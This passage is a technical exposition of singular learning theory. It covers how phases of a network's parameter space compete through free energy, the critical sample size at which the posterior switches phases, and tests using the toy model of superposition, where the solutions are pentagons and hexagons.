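One neural network contains many such competitors as regions of its parameter space. Suppose we divide the space into K regions, or phases, each containing a solution w_k that has the lowest loss in the region. The integral over the whole space is the sum of the integrals over the phases, so with F_k for the local free energy of phase k,

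F_n = −log [exp(−F_1) + … + exp(−F_K)]

The sum in brackets is at least its largest term and at most K times that term. The total free energy therefore lies between the smallest local free energy and that value minus log K. Watanabe (2024) gives this inequality in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*. Even with 1,000 phases, log K is only 6.9, so the phase with the lowest free energy almost determines the total.

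Local free energies also determine the posterior probability of each phase, which is proportional to exp(−F_k). If one phase's free energy is 5 units lower than another's, it is about 148 times as probable, and if it is 10 units lower, about 22,000 times.

The free energy formula applies to each phase separately, with its own loss L_k and local learning coefficient λ_k, provided the technical conditions hold there. Chen and colleagues collect the remaining terms into one number, c_k, which they treat as constant over the relevant range of n. They also replace the empirical loss by the population loss. The result is

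F_n ≈ min over k of [n L_k + λ_k log n + c_k]

The underlying principle is called internal model selection, because the posterior selects among regions of one model's parameter space much as statisticians select among models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* calls the regions themselves "internal models". The competition between phases follows from applying Bayes' rule to the whole parameter space, so nobody has to list the phases or compute a score for each.

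The constant c_k depends on several things:

- **The prior.** A phase gains if the prior is high near its solution. For a standard normal prior, Chen and colleagues approximate this contribution by half the squared distance of the solution from the origin, apart from a term common to all phases. Solutions at distances 2 and 3 contribute 2 and 4.5, so the nearer one has an advantage of 2.5 units.
- **The volume constant.** Two solutions with the same λ can have different values of c in the volume law.
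- **The number of copies.** If we count r copies of a solution that differ only by swapped hidden units as one phase, c_k falls by log r.

A prior that equals zero at the singularities is an exception, because it changes λ. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use as a neutral default, has this property. Watanabe points out that it makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of degenerate solutions. The preference for simple phases therefore requires a prior that gives them some weight, but it need not favor them.

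### The critical sample size

Let phase A be simple and phase B more accurate, so that L_A is greater than L_B. The difference between their free energies is

F_B − F_A = (λ_B − λ_A) log n − n (L_A − L_B) + (c_B − c_A)

Phase A holds more mass when this is positive, and phase B when it is negative. The critical sample size is the n at which it equals zero. If the constants are equal, the condition becomes

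n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

The right-hand side is the extra complexity of B divided by its reduction in loss. Elliott and colleagues obtain the same equation for reinforcement learning, where the regret of a policy (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) replaces loss and n is the number of recorded episodes.

In the two-unit network, the second working unit adds 1 to λ. If the second bend lowers the loss by 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the switch comes near n = 647. If it lowers the loss by 0.001, the ratio is 1,000 and the switch comes near n = 9,118. A benefit one-tenth as large thus requires about 14 times as much data.

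The function n/log n falls from infinity just above n = 1 to a minimum of about 2.72 at n = e, then rises, so the equation has two solutions for any ratio above 2.72. One of them is usually very close to n = 1 and is meaningless, because the formula describes large samples. Chen and colleagues consider only n greater than 3, where n/log n increases and the solution is unique. If the ratio is below 2.72, the equation has no solution, and B has the lower free energy at every n.

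What happens as n grows depends on how the two phases compare.

When B is more accurate and more complex than A, and the constants are equal, there is one transition at a meaningful sample size, from A to B. Unequal constants change the sample size at which it occurs, and a large enough constant in B's favor can remove it, because B is then preferred from the start. This is why Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior in the two regions can delay or eliminate a transition.

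**B is more accurate and no more complex.** If the constants are equal, B leads at every n and there is no transition. A transition can still occur if the prior favors A. Suppose B's loss is lower by 0.05 and its λ is lower by 1, but its constant is higher by 5. Then A leads until about n = 31. The coin example was such a case, since both coins were equally complex and the prior favored the fair one by log 99, or 4.6 units.

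When A and B are equally accurate, the terms proportional to n cancel, so the preference depends on complexity. If the constants are also equal, the phase with lower λ is favored by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. For a difference of 1, the odds are 100 to 1 at n = 100 and 10,000 to 1 at n = 10,000. *Patterning* (2026) likewise describes λ as the quantity that determines which algorithm the posterior favors among those with equal loss.

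When two phases are equally accurate but have different constants, more data can shift the preference from the complex phase to the simpler one. If the simpler phase has a λ lower by 1 but a constant higher by 5, the complex phase is preferred until n = e⁵, or about 148, and the simpler one after that. The usual shift from simple to complex therefore holds for transitions controlled by the balance between loss and λ, but not for every transition that a prior could produce.

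### A worked example

Suppose phase A has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, phase B has loss 0.05 and λ = 6, and their constants are equal. B saves 0.05 of loss for 4 units of complexity, so the ratio is 80. The solution of n/log n = 80 is about 497. (The other solution is n = 1.013.)

| n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.6 | 670,000 to 1 for A |
| 300 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 2,500 to 1 for A |
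| 497 | 62.1 | 62.1 | even |
| 700 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 6,600 to 1 for B |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 91.4 | 5 billion to 1 for B |

At n = 100, B fits the data better by 5 units, but its complexity penalty is 18.4 units larger. At n = 1,000, its advantage in fit has grown tenfold to 50 units, while the difference in complexity penalty has grown by only half, to 27.6.

The share of B rises from 10% to 90% between about n = 444 and n = 549. Near the crossing, the posterior is a mixture of two separate distributions, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explains, and all other phases have exponentially small shares. A random draw from the posterior at n = 497 is therefore equally likely to give a solution of type A or type B, rather than a compromise between them.

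The width of the transition also follows from the formula. With equal constants, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up a fraction of the critical sample size equal to about

4.4 / [(λ_B − λ_A)(log n* − 1)]

where n* is the critical size. In the example this is 21%. If λ differed by 100 and the critical size were 10,000, it would be about 0.5%, or 54 examples. Transitions between phases of very different complexity are therefore much more abrupt in relative terms. The single-parameter coin could not show this effect, because there only a stronger prior made the rise look steep.

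Constants moderately shift the sample size at which B becomes preferred. Adding 2 to B's constant makes B about seven times less probable at every n and moves the switch from n = 497 to about 544. The shift would matter less for a transition at a larger n, because log n grows while the constant does not. Chen and colleagues estimate that the complexity difference is the main influence on the critical size in their network, but that constants can still have a significant effect.

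These numbers describe a typical data set. In any particular data set, the gap in empirical loss differs somewhat from the gap of 0.05 in population loss, so the switch can come at a smaller or larger sample size.

### Many phases

When there are more than two phases, plotting each as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis, shows which can ever dominate. If the constants are equal, all points with the same free energy at a given n lie on a line with slope −(log n)/n. If this line is moved up from below the points, the first point it touches is the phase with the lowest free energy.

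With more data, the line becomes flatter, so the point of contact moves right, toward lower loss and higher λ. The line can touch only points on the lower convex boundary, which is the shape of a string pulled tight under the points. A phase above this boundary never dominates at leading order, whatever the sample size.

Two more phases, C and D, make the example more interesting:

| Phase | λ | Loss | Sample sizes at which it dominates |
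|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | up to about 497 |
| C | 4 | 0.08 | none |
| B | 6 | 0.05 | about 497 to 3,232 |
| D | 10 | 0.04 | above about 3,232 |

Phase C is more accurate than A and simpler than B, but it is never the preferred phase because its loss lies above the straight line from A to B, which is 0.075 at λ = 4. C overtakes A at about n = 647, but by then B already ranks above both. Chen and colleagues call it a local transition when any two phases change places in the ranking and a global transition when the top-ranked phase changes, so the change from A to C is only local.

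A slightly lower loss for C would change the sequence. At a loss of 0.07 instead of 0.08, C would lie below the line, and the posterior would move from A to C at about n = 399 and from C to B at about n = 647. At its actual loss of 0.08, C has a free energy 2.5 higher than that of A and B when they cross, and its share of the posterior never exceeds about 4%. Lowering C's constant term by more than 2.5 would also let it dominate the posterior over some range of n.

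Along the boundary, each later transition reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity. The move from A to B lowers it by 0.0125 per unit of λ, and the move from B to D lowers it by 0.0025. The reduction per unit must shrink because at any transition it equals (log n)/n, which falls as n grows. Chen and colleagues derive this condition in their study of a small network whose solutions resemble polygons.

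The posterior favors a solution with one extra unit of complexity λ if that solution lowers the loss by more than (log n)/n. This threshold is 0.046 at n = 100, 0.0069 at n = 1,000, and 0.000014 at n = 1,000,000. With large data sets, the posterior can therefore favor solutions that include very minor regularities, as long as each regularity lowers the loss by more than (log n)/n times the λ it adds.

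The condition also restricts which sequences of Bayesian transitions are possible. Suppose a learner first acquired a structure that saved little loss per unit of λ, and then one that saved much more. If the constants were equal, the intermediate phase would lie above the boundary, and the posterior would have moved directly from the first phase to the last. The posterior can skip intermediate phases because it weighs all regions at once.

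### Prediction error and the late switch

The phase with the lowest free energy need not be the one that predicts new data best. To see why, consider how a Bayesian learner predicts the next example. It averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. The probability that it assigns to example n + 1 is Z_(n+1)/Z_n, so its loss on that example is

F_(n+1) − F_n

Free energy is the sum of the learner's losses as it predicts the examples one at a time, starting with no data. The increase in free energy from one example to the next is the prediction error.

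Suppose the model can represent the true distribution exactly. The lowest possible average loss is then the entropy of that distribution, S. On average, F_n is approximately nS + λ log n, so the next example adds

S + λ [log(n+1) − log n] ≈ S + λ/n

The generalization error, G_n, is the average loss on new data in excess of S. Its expected value is therefore λ/n to leading order:

E[G_n] = λ/n

A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so its expected error at n = 10,000 is 0.05. A singular model of the same size but with λ = 50 would have an expected error of 0.005. Singular learning theory uses this difference to explain why a Bayesian network with far more parameters than examples can still predict well.

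The formula λ/n applies to predictions averaged over the full posterior, so it does not directly give the error of a single trained network. In Watanabe's 2024 review, the formula for other temperatures also contains the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihoods of individual examples vary across the posterior. This term cancels only at β = 1.

If the model cannot represent the truth, its best setting has some unavoidable excess loss, which adds to λ/n. The same reasoning applies to a learner confined to one phase. Its expected loss on a new example is approximately

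L_k + λ_k/n

whereas its free energy per example, without the constant, is approximately

L_k + λ_k (log n)/n

Both expressions include a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but complexity has log n times as much weight in free energy because it includes the errors made on all earlier examples, when there was little data and complexity added more to the error.

In the example, A and B predict equally well at n = 80, where both have an expected loss of 0.125, and B predicts better at larger n. At n = 300 the expected loss is 0.107 for A and 0.070 for B, yet A still has 2,500 times as much posterior weight as B. The posterior switches to B only at n = 497, which is larger than 80 by a factor of log 497, or 6.2. Similarly, D predicts better than B from n = 400 but dominates the posterior only from about n = 3,232.

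Until n = 80, A predicts the next example better, so the odds move in its favor, reaching about 750,000 to 1. From then on B predicts better, but the odds don't favor B until it has offset A's entire lead, which explains the delay. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) named this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*.

They illustrated it with the text of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicted each character from the previous character, and a more complex model used the previous two. The simple model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. The complex model predicted better after that, but a Bayesian mixture of the two began to follow it only at about 310,000 characters, when the complex model had made up the lead. The same arithmetic applies to regions of one network, although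 this example used separate models.

Van Erven and colleagues attribute the delay to the usual prior's assumption that a single model is best at all sample sizes. They propose a prior over sequences of models, which lets a learner use the simple model for early examples and the complex one for later examples. On Wilde's text, this learner began to follow the complex model almost as soon as that model predicted better. The late switch thus results from ordinary Bayesian learning with a fixed prior, and combining the same solutions differently can avoid it.

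The ordinary method still guarantees that its total loss over the whole sequence exceeds that of the best single model by at most the negative logarithm of that model's prior probability. It does well on total loss even when another model would do better on the next example.

According to Watanabe's review, the set of parameters on which the posterior concentrates is not the one with the lowest generalization error. The online explainer *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* explains that the two criteria balance bias and variance differently, where bias is the loss of the best setting in a phase and variance is the penalty for complexity. Statistics has a similar conflict between the Bayesian information criterion, which is good at identifying a true model, and the Akaike information criterion, which often gives better predictions.

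The two criteria agree when phases have equal loss, since both then favor the lowest λ. Levine points out that among solutions that all represent the truth exactly, the posterior share of the most degenerate ones grows with n, and these also generalize best according to the formula λ/n. Generalizing here means performing well on new data from the same distribution as the training examples. Two solutions can agree on that distribution and disagree on other inputs, and Levine notes that the theory does not guarantee that the solution with the lower λ is the one the designer intended.

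A plot of expected loss against n should therefore have steps. In the example, the loss first falls toward phase A's loss of 0.10, then drops from about 0.10 to 0.06 as the posterior moves to B, and later from about 0.052 to 0.043 as the posterior moves to D. The explainer describes learning in deep networks as a series of such jumps from one singularity to another. On this view, even a very large data set does not bring the posterior to a regular parameter, so a network never reaches the large-sample behavior of classical statistics.

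## Testing the prediction by sampling posteriors

To test the formula for the critical sample size directly, researchers need a network with known phases, an exact loss and λ for each phase, and few enough parameters for a sampler to explore the whole posterior. Chen and colleagues used such a network, the toy model of superposition, and compared the predicted switch between phases with posterior samples at different values of n. Other experiments tested the same trade-off between loss and λ by changing the true distribution or the temperature while holding n fixed.

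### Six features in two dimensions

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022. They wanted to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. In the main version that Chen and colleagues studied, the input x consists of six features, each a number between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct all six:

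f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, so each feature i has a weight vector W_i in the plane. The entries of W and the six biases in b make 18 parameters in total.

The data are extremely sparse, with a single active feature in each example. That feature is picked at random, and its value μ is uniform between 0 and 1. If feature j is active, output i is ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_i). Output j should equal μ and the other five should be 0. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the outputs.

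This loss has an exact formula, because averaging over μ requires only elementary integrals. Suppose the vectors of two different features have a positive dot product p, and the bias b_i lies between −p and 0. The unwanted output i is zero until μ reaches −b_i/p, and its average square is (p + b_i)³/(3p). The other cases are similar. A feature that the network ignores completely has an average squared error of 1/3 when it is active. It is active in one example in six, so it adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss.

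### Why the solutions are polygons

Four vectors of length 1, each at right angles to the next, reconstruct four features perfectly when the biases are zero. Their dot products with each other are 0 or −1, and the ReLU turns the negative outputs into zeros. The network does not represent the other two features, so the loss is 2/18, or 0.111.

With five vectors, some overlap is unavoidable. In the best regular pentagon, neighboring vectors have a dot product of 0.42, so an active feature also produces some output for its neighbors. When the feature is at full strength, a bias of −0.28 removes about two-thirds of this interference. The vectors have length 1.17 rather than 1, which partly makes up for what the bias subtracts from the correct output. The five features together add only 0.013 to the loss, while the ignored sixth feature adds 0.056.

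The hexagon represents all six features, but less accurately than the pentagon represents its five. Its vectors are closer together, so it needs a more negative bias, −0.62, and inputs below about 0.35 produce no output. Each feature adds about three times as much to the loss as a represented feature does in the pentagon, but the total loss is still lower because the hexagon doesn't leave out a feature.

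Chen and colleagues used symmetry to prove that these polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In a regular polygon, all vectors have the same length, bias and angles to their neighbors, so the loss has the same derivative with respect to every length, and likewise for every bias and every angle. The angles must add up to 360°, so widening one means narrowing others, and the equal derivatives cancel. The researchers then solved the two remaining equations numerically for the common length and the common bias.

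The pentagon is also a critical point when there are six features. If the sixth vector is zero and its bias is negative, the sixth output is always zero, and small changes to that vector or bias have no effect. Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points for the six-feature model, including many variants of the square, and do not claim the list is complete.

One variant of the pentagon matters for the test. Its sixth bias is positive, so its sixth output is a constant. The best constant is 1/12, the feature's average value over all examples, and it lowers the loss by 0.007.

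| Solution | λ | Loss L | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.624 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.628 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.378 |

The loss rises quadratically around all three solutions, so λ is half the number of independent directions in which it rises. Rotating all the vectors together never changes the output, so at most 17 of the 18 directions count. All 17 count for the hexagon, which gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth vector and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. The difference of 1.5 comes from these three parameters, which are fixed in the hexagon. They are also fixed in the solution with the positive bias, since the bias must equal 1/12 and the vector must stay at zero.

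### The predicted switch

The hexagon's loss is lower than the pentagon's by 0.02055, and its λ is higher by 1.5. The prior is standard normal, so its contribution to the constant is again half the squared distance from the origin. The hexagon has more and longer vectors, as well as larger biases, so its constant is higher by 2.7535. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535

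The solution is n = 601, where both sides are about 12.35. Without the constant prior term, the switch would come much earlier, at about n = 445.

The formula predicts a fairly gradual change. If we consider only the ordinary pentagon and the hexagon, the hexagon's share of the posterior should be 14% at n = 500 and 86% at n = 700. The pentagon with a positive bias should never have the largest share, because it has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss. It should overtake the ordinary pentagon only at about n = 1,600, long after the hexagon does.

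### What the samples showed

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Over a long enough run, such a method visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. The No-U-Turn sampler uses the gradient to make long moves and stops each move when the path begins to turn back.

For each n, the researchers generated ten data sets. They ran six chains on each, from random starting points, for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500. Keeping every tenth step gave 3,000 samples per data set.

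They then sorted the samples into phases by counting the corners of the convex hull of the six weight vectors, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around their tips. They used the number of positive biases to separate the variants. This method can misclassify samples, because a sample can have five corners without being close to the pentagon solution. As a check, they used t-SNE, a technique that plots similar samples close together, with a measure of similarity that ignores rotations and the order of the features. They inspected samples from each cluster at several values of n.

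The most common phase changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. The pentagon with a positive bias was present throughout this transition but was always much rarer.

The method works only in a limited range of n. Below about n = 400, the posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from any known solution or near the border between two regions. Squares with large negative biases also become common there, and the sorting method doesn't distinguish them from ordinary squares. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into the results for small n.

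The earlier switch from squares to pentagons can't be tested either, because both estimates of its critical size fall in the unreliable range. For a square with one positive bias, they put the critical size at about 380, assuming a difference in λ of 2. With their own sampled estimate of the square's λ, about 5.8, it would be about 240.

At large n, the sampler fails. At n = 4,000, the hexagon should hold nearly all of the posterior, because its free energy under the formula is about 52 units lower than that of the pentagon with a positive bias. But most chains settled in that pentagon phase early and rarely left it. The proportion of hexagons mainly reflected how many chains happened to start near one.

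### How strong the agreement is

The match between 601 and the observed range looks impressive, but several uncertainties are larger than the gap between them.

The calculation includes only one of the constants that affect the switch. Near a quadratic minimum, each constrained direction contributes a factor of √(2π/(nκ)) to the integral over parameters, where κ is the curvature in that direction. The λ log n term already accounts for n, but 2π and κ belong to the constant. The hexagon has three more constrained directions than the pentagon, so the factors of 2π alone lower its relative free energy by 1.5 log 2π, or 2.76 units, which almost exactly cancels the prior term. The curvatures and the range of the pentagon's three free parameters also contribute. Near n = 601, each unit of free-energy difference moves the switch by about 55 examples, so the prediction is accurate only if the omitted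 constants are small or happen to cancel.

The likelihood raises another problem. Chen and colleagues define it as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²) and say their sampler uses this definition, but they calculate the critical size from a loss without the factor ½. Including the factor halves the difference in loss, and the same equation then gives a critical size of about 1,316. The paper leaves two explanations open. The sampler's code may have left out the factor, or it may have included it and the omitted constants favored the hexagon by nearly 6 units, enough to bring the switch back to about 650.

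Chance differences between data sets also shift the switch. The hexagon's advantage comes entirely from examples in which the feature the pentagon ignores is active. About 100 of 600 examples are of this kind, but their number and sizes vary. Calculated from the two polygons' outputs, the difference in total loss at n = 600 has a standard deviation of a little over 4 units, without the factor ½. In a single data set, the switch could therefore easily come 200 examples earlier or later than predicted. Averaging over ten data sets reduces this variation to a standard error of roughly 75 examples.

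The result still favors λ over a parameter count. A count gives both polygons the same complexity, 18/2 = 9, so the log n terms cancel, and the prior term alone would put the switch at n = 134. To move it to 601 without a difference in complexity, other constants would have to favor the pentagon by nearly 10 more units. But one switch isn't enough to establish that the pentagon's advantage grows with log n, because a large enough constant would put the switch at the same n. Researchers would need to observe switches at several widely spaced sample sizes to tell the two explanations apart.

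The versions with four and five features add a little evidence. With four features, the square reconstructs everything perfectly, and it was the dominant phase at every n, as predicted. With five features, the samples switched from the square to the pentagon as n grew. A square with one positive bias never dominated, as the theory predicts, even though it has a lower loss than the ordinary square.

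The predicted critical size is much less precise for five features. The loss is not twice differentiable at the square, because small changes in different directions make different outputs start or stop responding. Chen and colleagues obtained four possible values of λ, from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. With the same prior approximation as before, these values give critical sizes from n = 186 to n = 383.

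In an online account of a small project, Neubauer and Assis write that they reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues. Their further experiments are about training on less sparse data and do not add another test of how the posterior changes with n.

### Changing the true distribution

Two years before the polygon study, Liam Carroll's master's thesis used posterior sampling to look for phase transitions in small ReLU networks. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll reports finding both first-order and second-order transitions "by varying the true distribution". The experiments therefore test the balance between loss and complexity, but not the prediction that more data will shift that balance.

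In one experiment, a network with two inputs and two hidden units learned from data generated by a second network of the same form. The weights of the second network's two hidden units initially pointed in different directions, and Carroll rotated them towards each other from one run to the next. By the end, a single unit could produce the same function as the two together. A network with one working unit needs five parameters, and one with two needs nine.

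For each angle between the true units, the study drew 20,000 samples in each of four trials. When one unit was enough to represent the truth exactly, almost the entire posterior was in the one-unit phase, although two-unit solutions fitted equally well. Most of the posterior was also in the one-unit phase when the truth needed two units, if the second made little difference to the loss. As the angle increased, the one-unit solution became less accurate, and the posterior shifted to the two-unit phase.

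This is a first-order transition, in which the posterior shifts from favoring one phase to favoring another. Chen and colleagues varied the sample size n and kept the loss gap between the phases fixed, while Carroll varied the gap. Both methods can reach the boundary between two phases, but varying the gap doesn't show how the boundary moves as n grows.

In the other experiment, the weights of three hidden units could point in either of two opposite sets of directions and still give the same function. Carroll then rescaled one of the true weights so that only one arrangement could represent the true function exactly. The other arrangement's share of the posterior samples shrank to zero. Carroll classes this as a second-order transition because a solution stops being optimal as the true function changes.

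The normal prior may have contributed to the preference for one unit, since it favors small weights. The preference remained with a flatter prior, but some chains became unstable and returned samples with very high loss. The theory is also less secure here than for the polygons, because the loss of a ReLU network is not analytic in general. Carroll relied on a later result by Watanabe that bounds the free energy using the number of parameters in the smallest network that can represent the truth.

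### Specific heat as a sign of a transition

The experiments so far identified phases by examining samples. In *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning*, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada proposed the Bayesian specific heat, a single number that changes sharply at a transition. It measures how much the average total loss, n L_n(w), rises with the temperature 1/β, just as specific heat in physics measures how much a substance's energy rises with temperature.

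For large n, the specific heat approaches λ, because the average total excess loss is approximately λ/β. A plateau therefore suggests that one solution dominates, and a rapid change suggests that the posterior is moving to a solution with a different λ.

Tokuda and colleagues tested this on a radial basis function network, which represents a curve as a sum of bell-shaped bumps with adjustable heights, widths and centers. They generated 100 data sets from a true curve with two bumps. Each data set contained 101 points with very little noise. They then fitted one-bump and two-bump networks.

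They kept the number of points n fixed, varied β, and plotted the results against an "effective" amount of data, nβγ, where γ is the inverse of the noise variance. Lowering β therefore stands in for having fewer or noisier measurements.

The two-bump network had three plateaus, which Tokuda and colleagues compare to the three states of matter. With very little effective data, the posterior remained spread out. With more, it concentrated on solutions that used both units to represent a single bump. With enough data, it concentrated on solutions that represented both bumps. The first change also occurred in the one-bump network, and they attribute it to the prior. The second occurred only in the two-bump network, where the redundant unit makes the one-bump solution singular.

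The second change came at an effective data amount of about 10,000. Near the same value, the free energy of the two-bump network fell below that of the one-bump network. Two different calculations thus gave about the same amount of data needed to recognize the second bump.

Their sampling method was also better suited to separated phases. Exchange Monte Carlo runs copies of the sampler at many temperatures and lets them swap positions. A low-temperature copy stuck in one phase can then reach another through the hotter copies, which move more freely. This addresses the kind of trapping that made the polygon experiment fail at n = 4,000.

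Even so, the minimum of 10,000 can't be read as a number of examples. With 101 points and γ = 1,000,000, it corresponds to a β of about 0.0001. Lowering β does not reproduce the larger chance errors of a smaller or noisier sample, and those errors could move the transition in any particular data set.

*Minimum required data amount in Bayesian inference*, a poster abstract from later that year (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2015), relates such changes to "crossovers or phase transitions". A crossover is a smooth change from one kind of behavior to another. Every change in the posterior is smooth at finite n, so a steep rise in the specific heat alone is not enough to tell a crossover from a phase transition.

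## Where the large-sample formula can fail

The free energy formula describes what happens as n goes to infinity, but a phase transition happens at a particular finite n. In the infinite limit no transitions remain, because the posterior is already concentrated entirely on the phase with the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension, and they think it may be hard to determine by theory alone whether the formula is accurate over a given range of n.

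### Bounded terms can be large

The formula's last term stays bounded as n grows, but the formula doesn't give its size. Chen and colleagues call such terms "not well-understood" and include only the prior's contribution. Elliott and colleagues leave the last term out of their equation for the critical size and treat whether this is reasonable as an empirical question.

A single parameter with a standard normal prior shows how much the last term can contain. If the loss is quadratic around zero with curvature κ, the parameter adds exactly

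½ log(1 + nκ)

to the free energy. The formula keeps ½ log n and assigns the rest to the constant. For κ = 1 the two nearly agree. For κ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the true cost is 1.2 while ½ log n is 3.5.

This can change the earlier worked example, in which phase B had a loss 0.05 lower and a λ 4 higher. That difference in λ corresponds to eight constrained parameters. If each has curvature 1, the switch comes at about n = 497, as before. With curvature 0.1 it comes at about n = 265, and with curvature 0.01 there is no switch, because B is preferred at every n. A wider prior delays the switch. With curvature 0.1, raising the prior standard deviation from 1 to 10 moves the switch from about n = 265 to about n = 710.

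These constants also add up. A phase with a thousand more constrained parameters has a thousand more of them, so in a large network the bounded term can be comparable in size to λ log n at any realistic sample size.

Chen and colleagues reply that constants matter less for transitions at large n. Even at a fairly small n, adding the prior term raised their estimate of where one switch from squares to pentagons occurs only from 327 to 380. A defender of the theory, commenting on Joar Skalse's 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, called the validity of asymptotics "an empirical question". The defender was pleasantly surprised by how well the formula had worked for the polygons at fairly small n, but considered its usefulness for language models an open question. As noted earlier, though, the omitted constants make the polygon result weaker evidence for the formula than it seems.

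### The variance condition at second-best solutions

The formula also needs the variance condition from its derivation. This condition limits the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best setting w₀ and a nearby setting w, relative to the excess loss of w. Under this condition, a setting that is almost as good as w₀ must also make almost the same predictions. Without it, chance features of the data can outweigh the small difference in loss.

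The condition is known to hold for regular models and for models that can represent the truth, but the simple phase in a transition usually fits neither case. Its best solution has a higher loss than the best one elsewhere, so it can't represent the truth, and it is usually degenerate, so the phase isn't regular either. The general guarantee therefore doesn't cover this phase, even though the theory is meant to explain its early lead.

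The large-sample formula can fail even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the model predicts two numbers, (w, w²/2), while the true averages are (0, 1) and the noise is standard normal. The best setting is w = 0. Moving away from it changes the predictions in proportion to w, but the squared distance from the truth rises only by w⁴/4, because the curve of predictions bends around the truth. Noise can then favor a nonzero w by an amount of order n^(1/3), which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. At n = 1,000, a chance deviation of one standard deviation changes the free energy by about 9 units, while λ log n is 1.7.

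*Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010) gives a closely related condition. The excess loss of w must be at least a fixed multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of w₀ and w. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A singular model that can't represent the truth may or may not satisfy this condition.

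The condition fails when two different distributions are equally good. For example, a model of a fair coin might allow only 0.4 or 0.6 as the probability of heads. Both values have the same population loss, but after 10,000 tosses their log-likelihoods typically differ by about 40. The posterior then strongly favors one wrong value over the other by chance. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) derives terms for this case that the usual formula lacks.

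Chen and colleagues assume the condition holds for every phase. Elliott and colleagues prove their version of it for global minima, under an assumption about rewards, and say that it must be checked at other degenerate minima. Their formula holds at every local minimum without the condition if the population regret replaces the noisy empirical regret.

The check is easy in many simple cases. If the free directions leave the function unchanged and the loss rises quadratically in all the others, a nearby parameter setting can't change the predictions much without also raising the loss. The pentagon and the hexagon both meet these conditions.

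### True distributions near a singularity

The learning coefficient λ can jump when the true distribution changes only slightly. In a simple layered model, λ is 1/2 if the true function is zero and N/2 if it is nonzero, however small. Real data rarely come from a distribution exactly at a singularity, so the behavior near singularities matters.

Watanabe and Amari (2003), in *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities*, studied this by letting the truth approach the singularity as n grows, at a Kullback–Leibler distance proportional to 1/n. Their shorter conference paper, *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, uses the model

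y = a (b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) + noise

where the e's are fixed, uncorrelated functions of average square 1 and the noise is standard normal. If a = 0 or every b is zero, the model outputs zero, and these settings are the singularities.

They found that n times the generalization error, which equals λ in the usual theory, depends on s√n, where s is the root-mean-square size of the true function. This number acts as an effective λ. For a fixed true function, s√n grows with the sample size, so the effective λ changes as data arrive. Evaluating their formula for N = 6 and s = 0.1 gives:

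| n | s√n | Effective λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.9 |

The effective λ rises toward a limit of 3 as n grows, completing about 90% of its rise by n = 2,500, with no jump. If we had treated the zero function and the true function as two phases with equal constants, the formula would have predicted a later and sharper change. The loss gap is 0.005 and the difference in λ is 2.5, which would put a switch at about n = 4,170, with most of the change between roughly 3,700 and 4,700.

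The bounded term explains the discrepancy. Many combinations of a and b produce functions close to zero, so a smooth prior on the parameters puts a high density on small functions. This adds (N − 1) log s to the free energy near the true function, which is −11.5 units in the example. The term is constant for any one true function, but it decreases without limit as s approaches zero. When the solutions are this close together, describing them as two phases with separate constants is inaccurate.

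Watanabe and Amari also found that for N = 2 and N = 3, some true functions near a singularity give a larger generalization error than a regular model with N parameters would have. For N of 4 or more, the error is smaller than the regular model's at every distance from the singularity. This is a good reply to the objection that exact singularities never occur, because a singularity can improve predictions even when the true function only lies near it. However, it does not support the claim that the transition is sharp.

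The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* extends this objection by pointing out that a small error in an idealized description of the loss can remove the singularity. Its main example is factoring a weight matrix from a trained network into two smaller matrices. The theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, the singular values often shrink gradually, roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th value. With an exponent of −0.5, the 100th value is 0.100 and the 101st is 0.0995, so there is no natural cutoff between zero and nonzero values.

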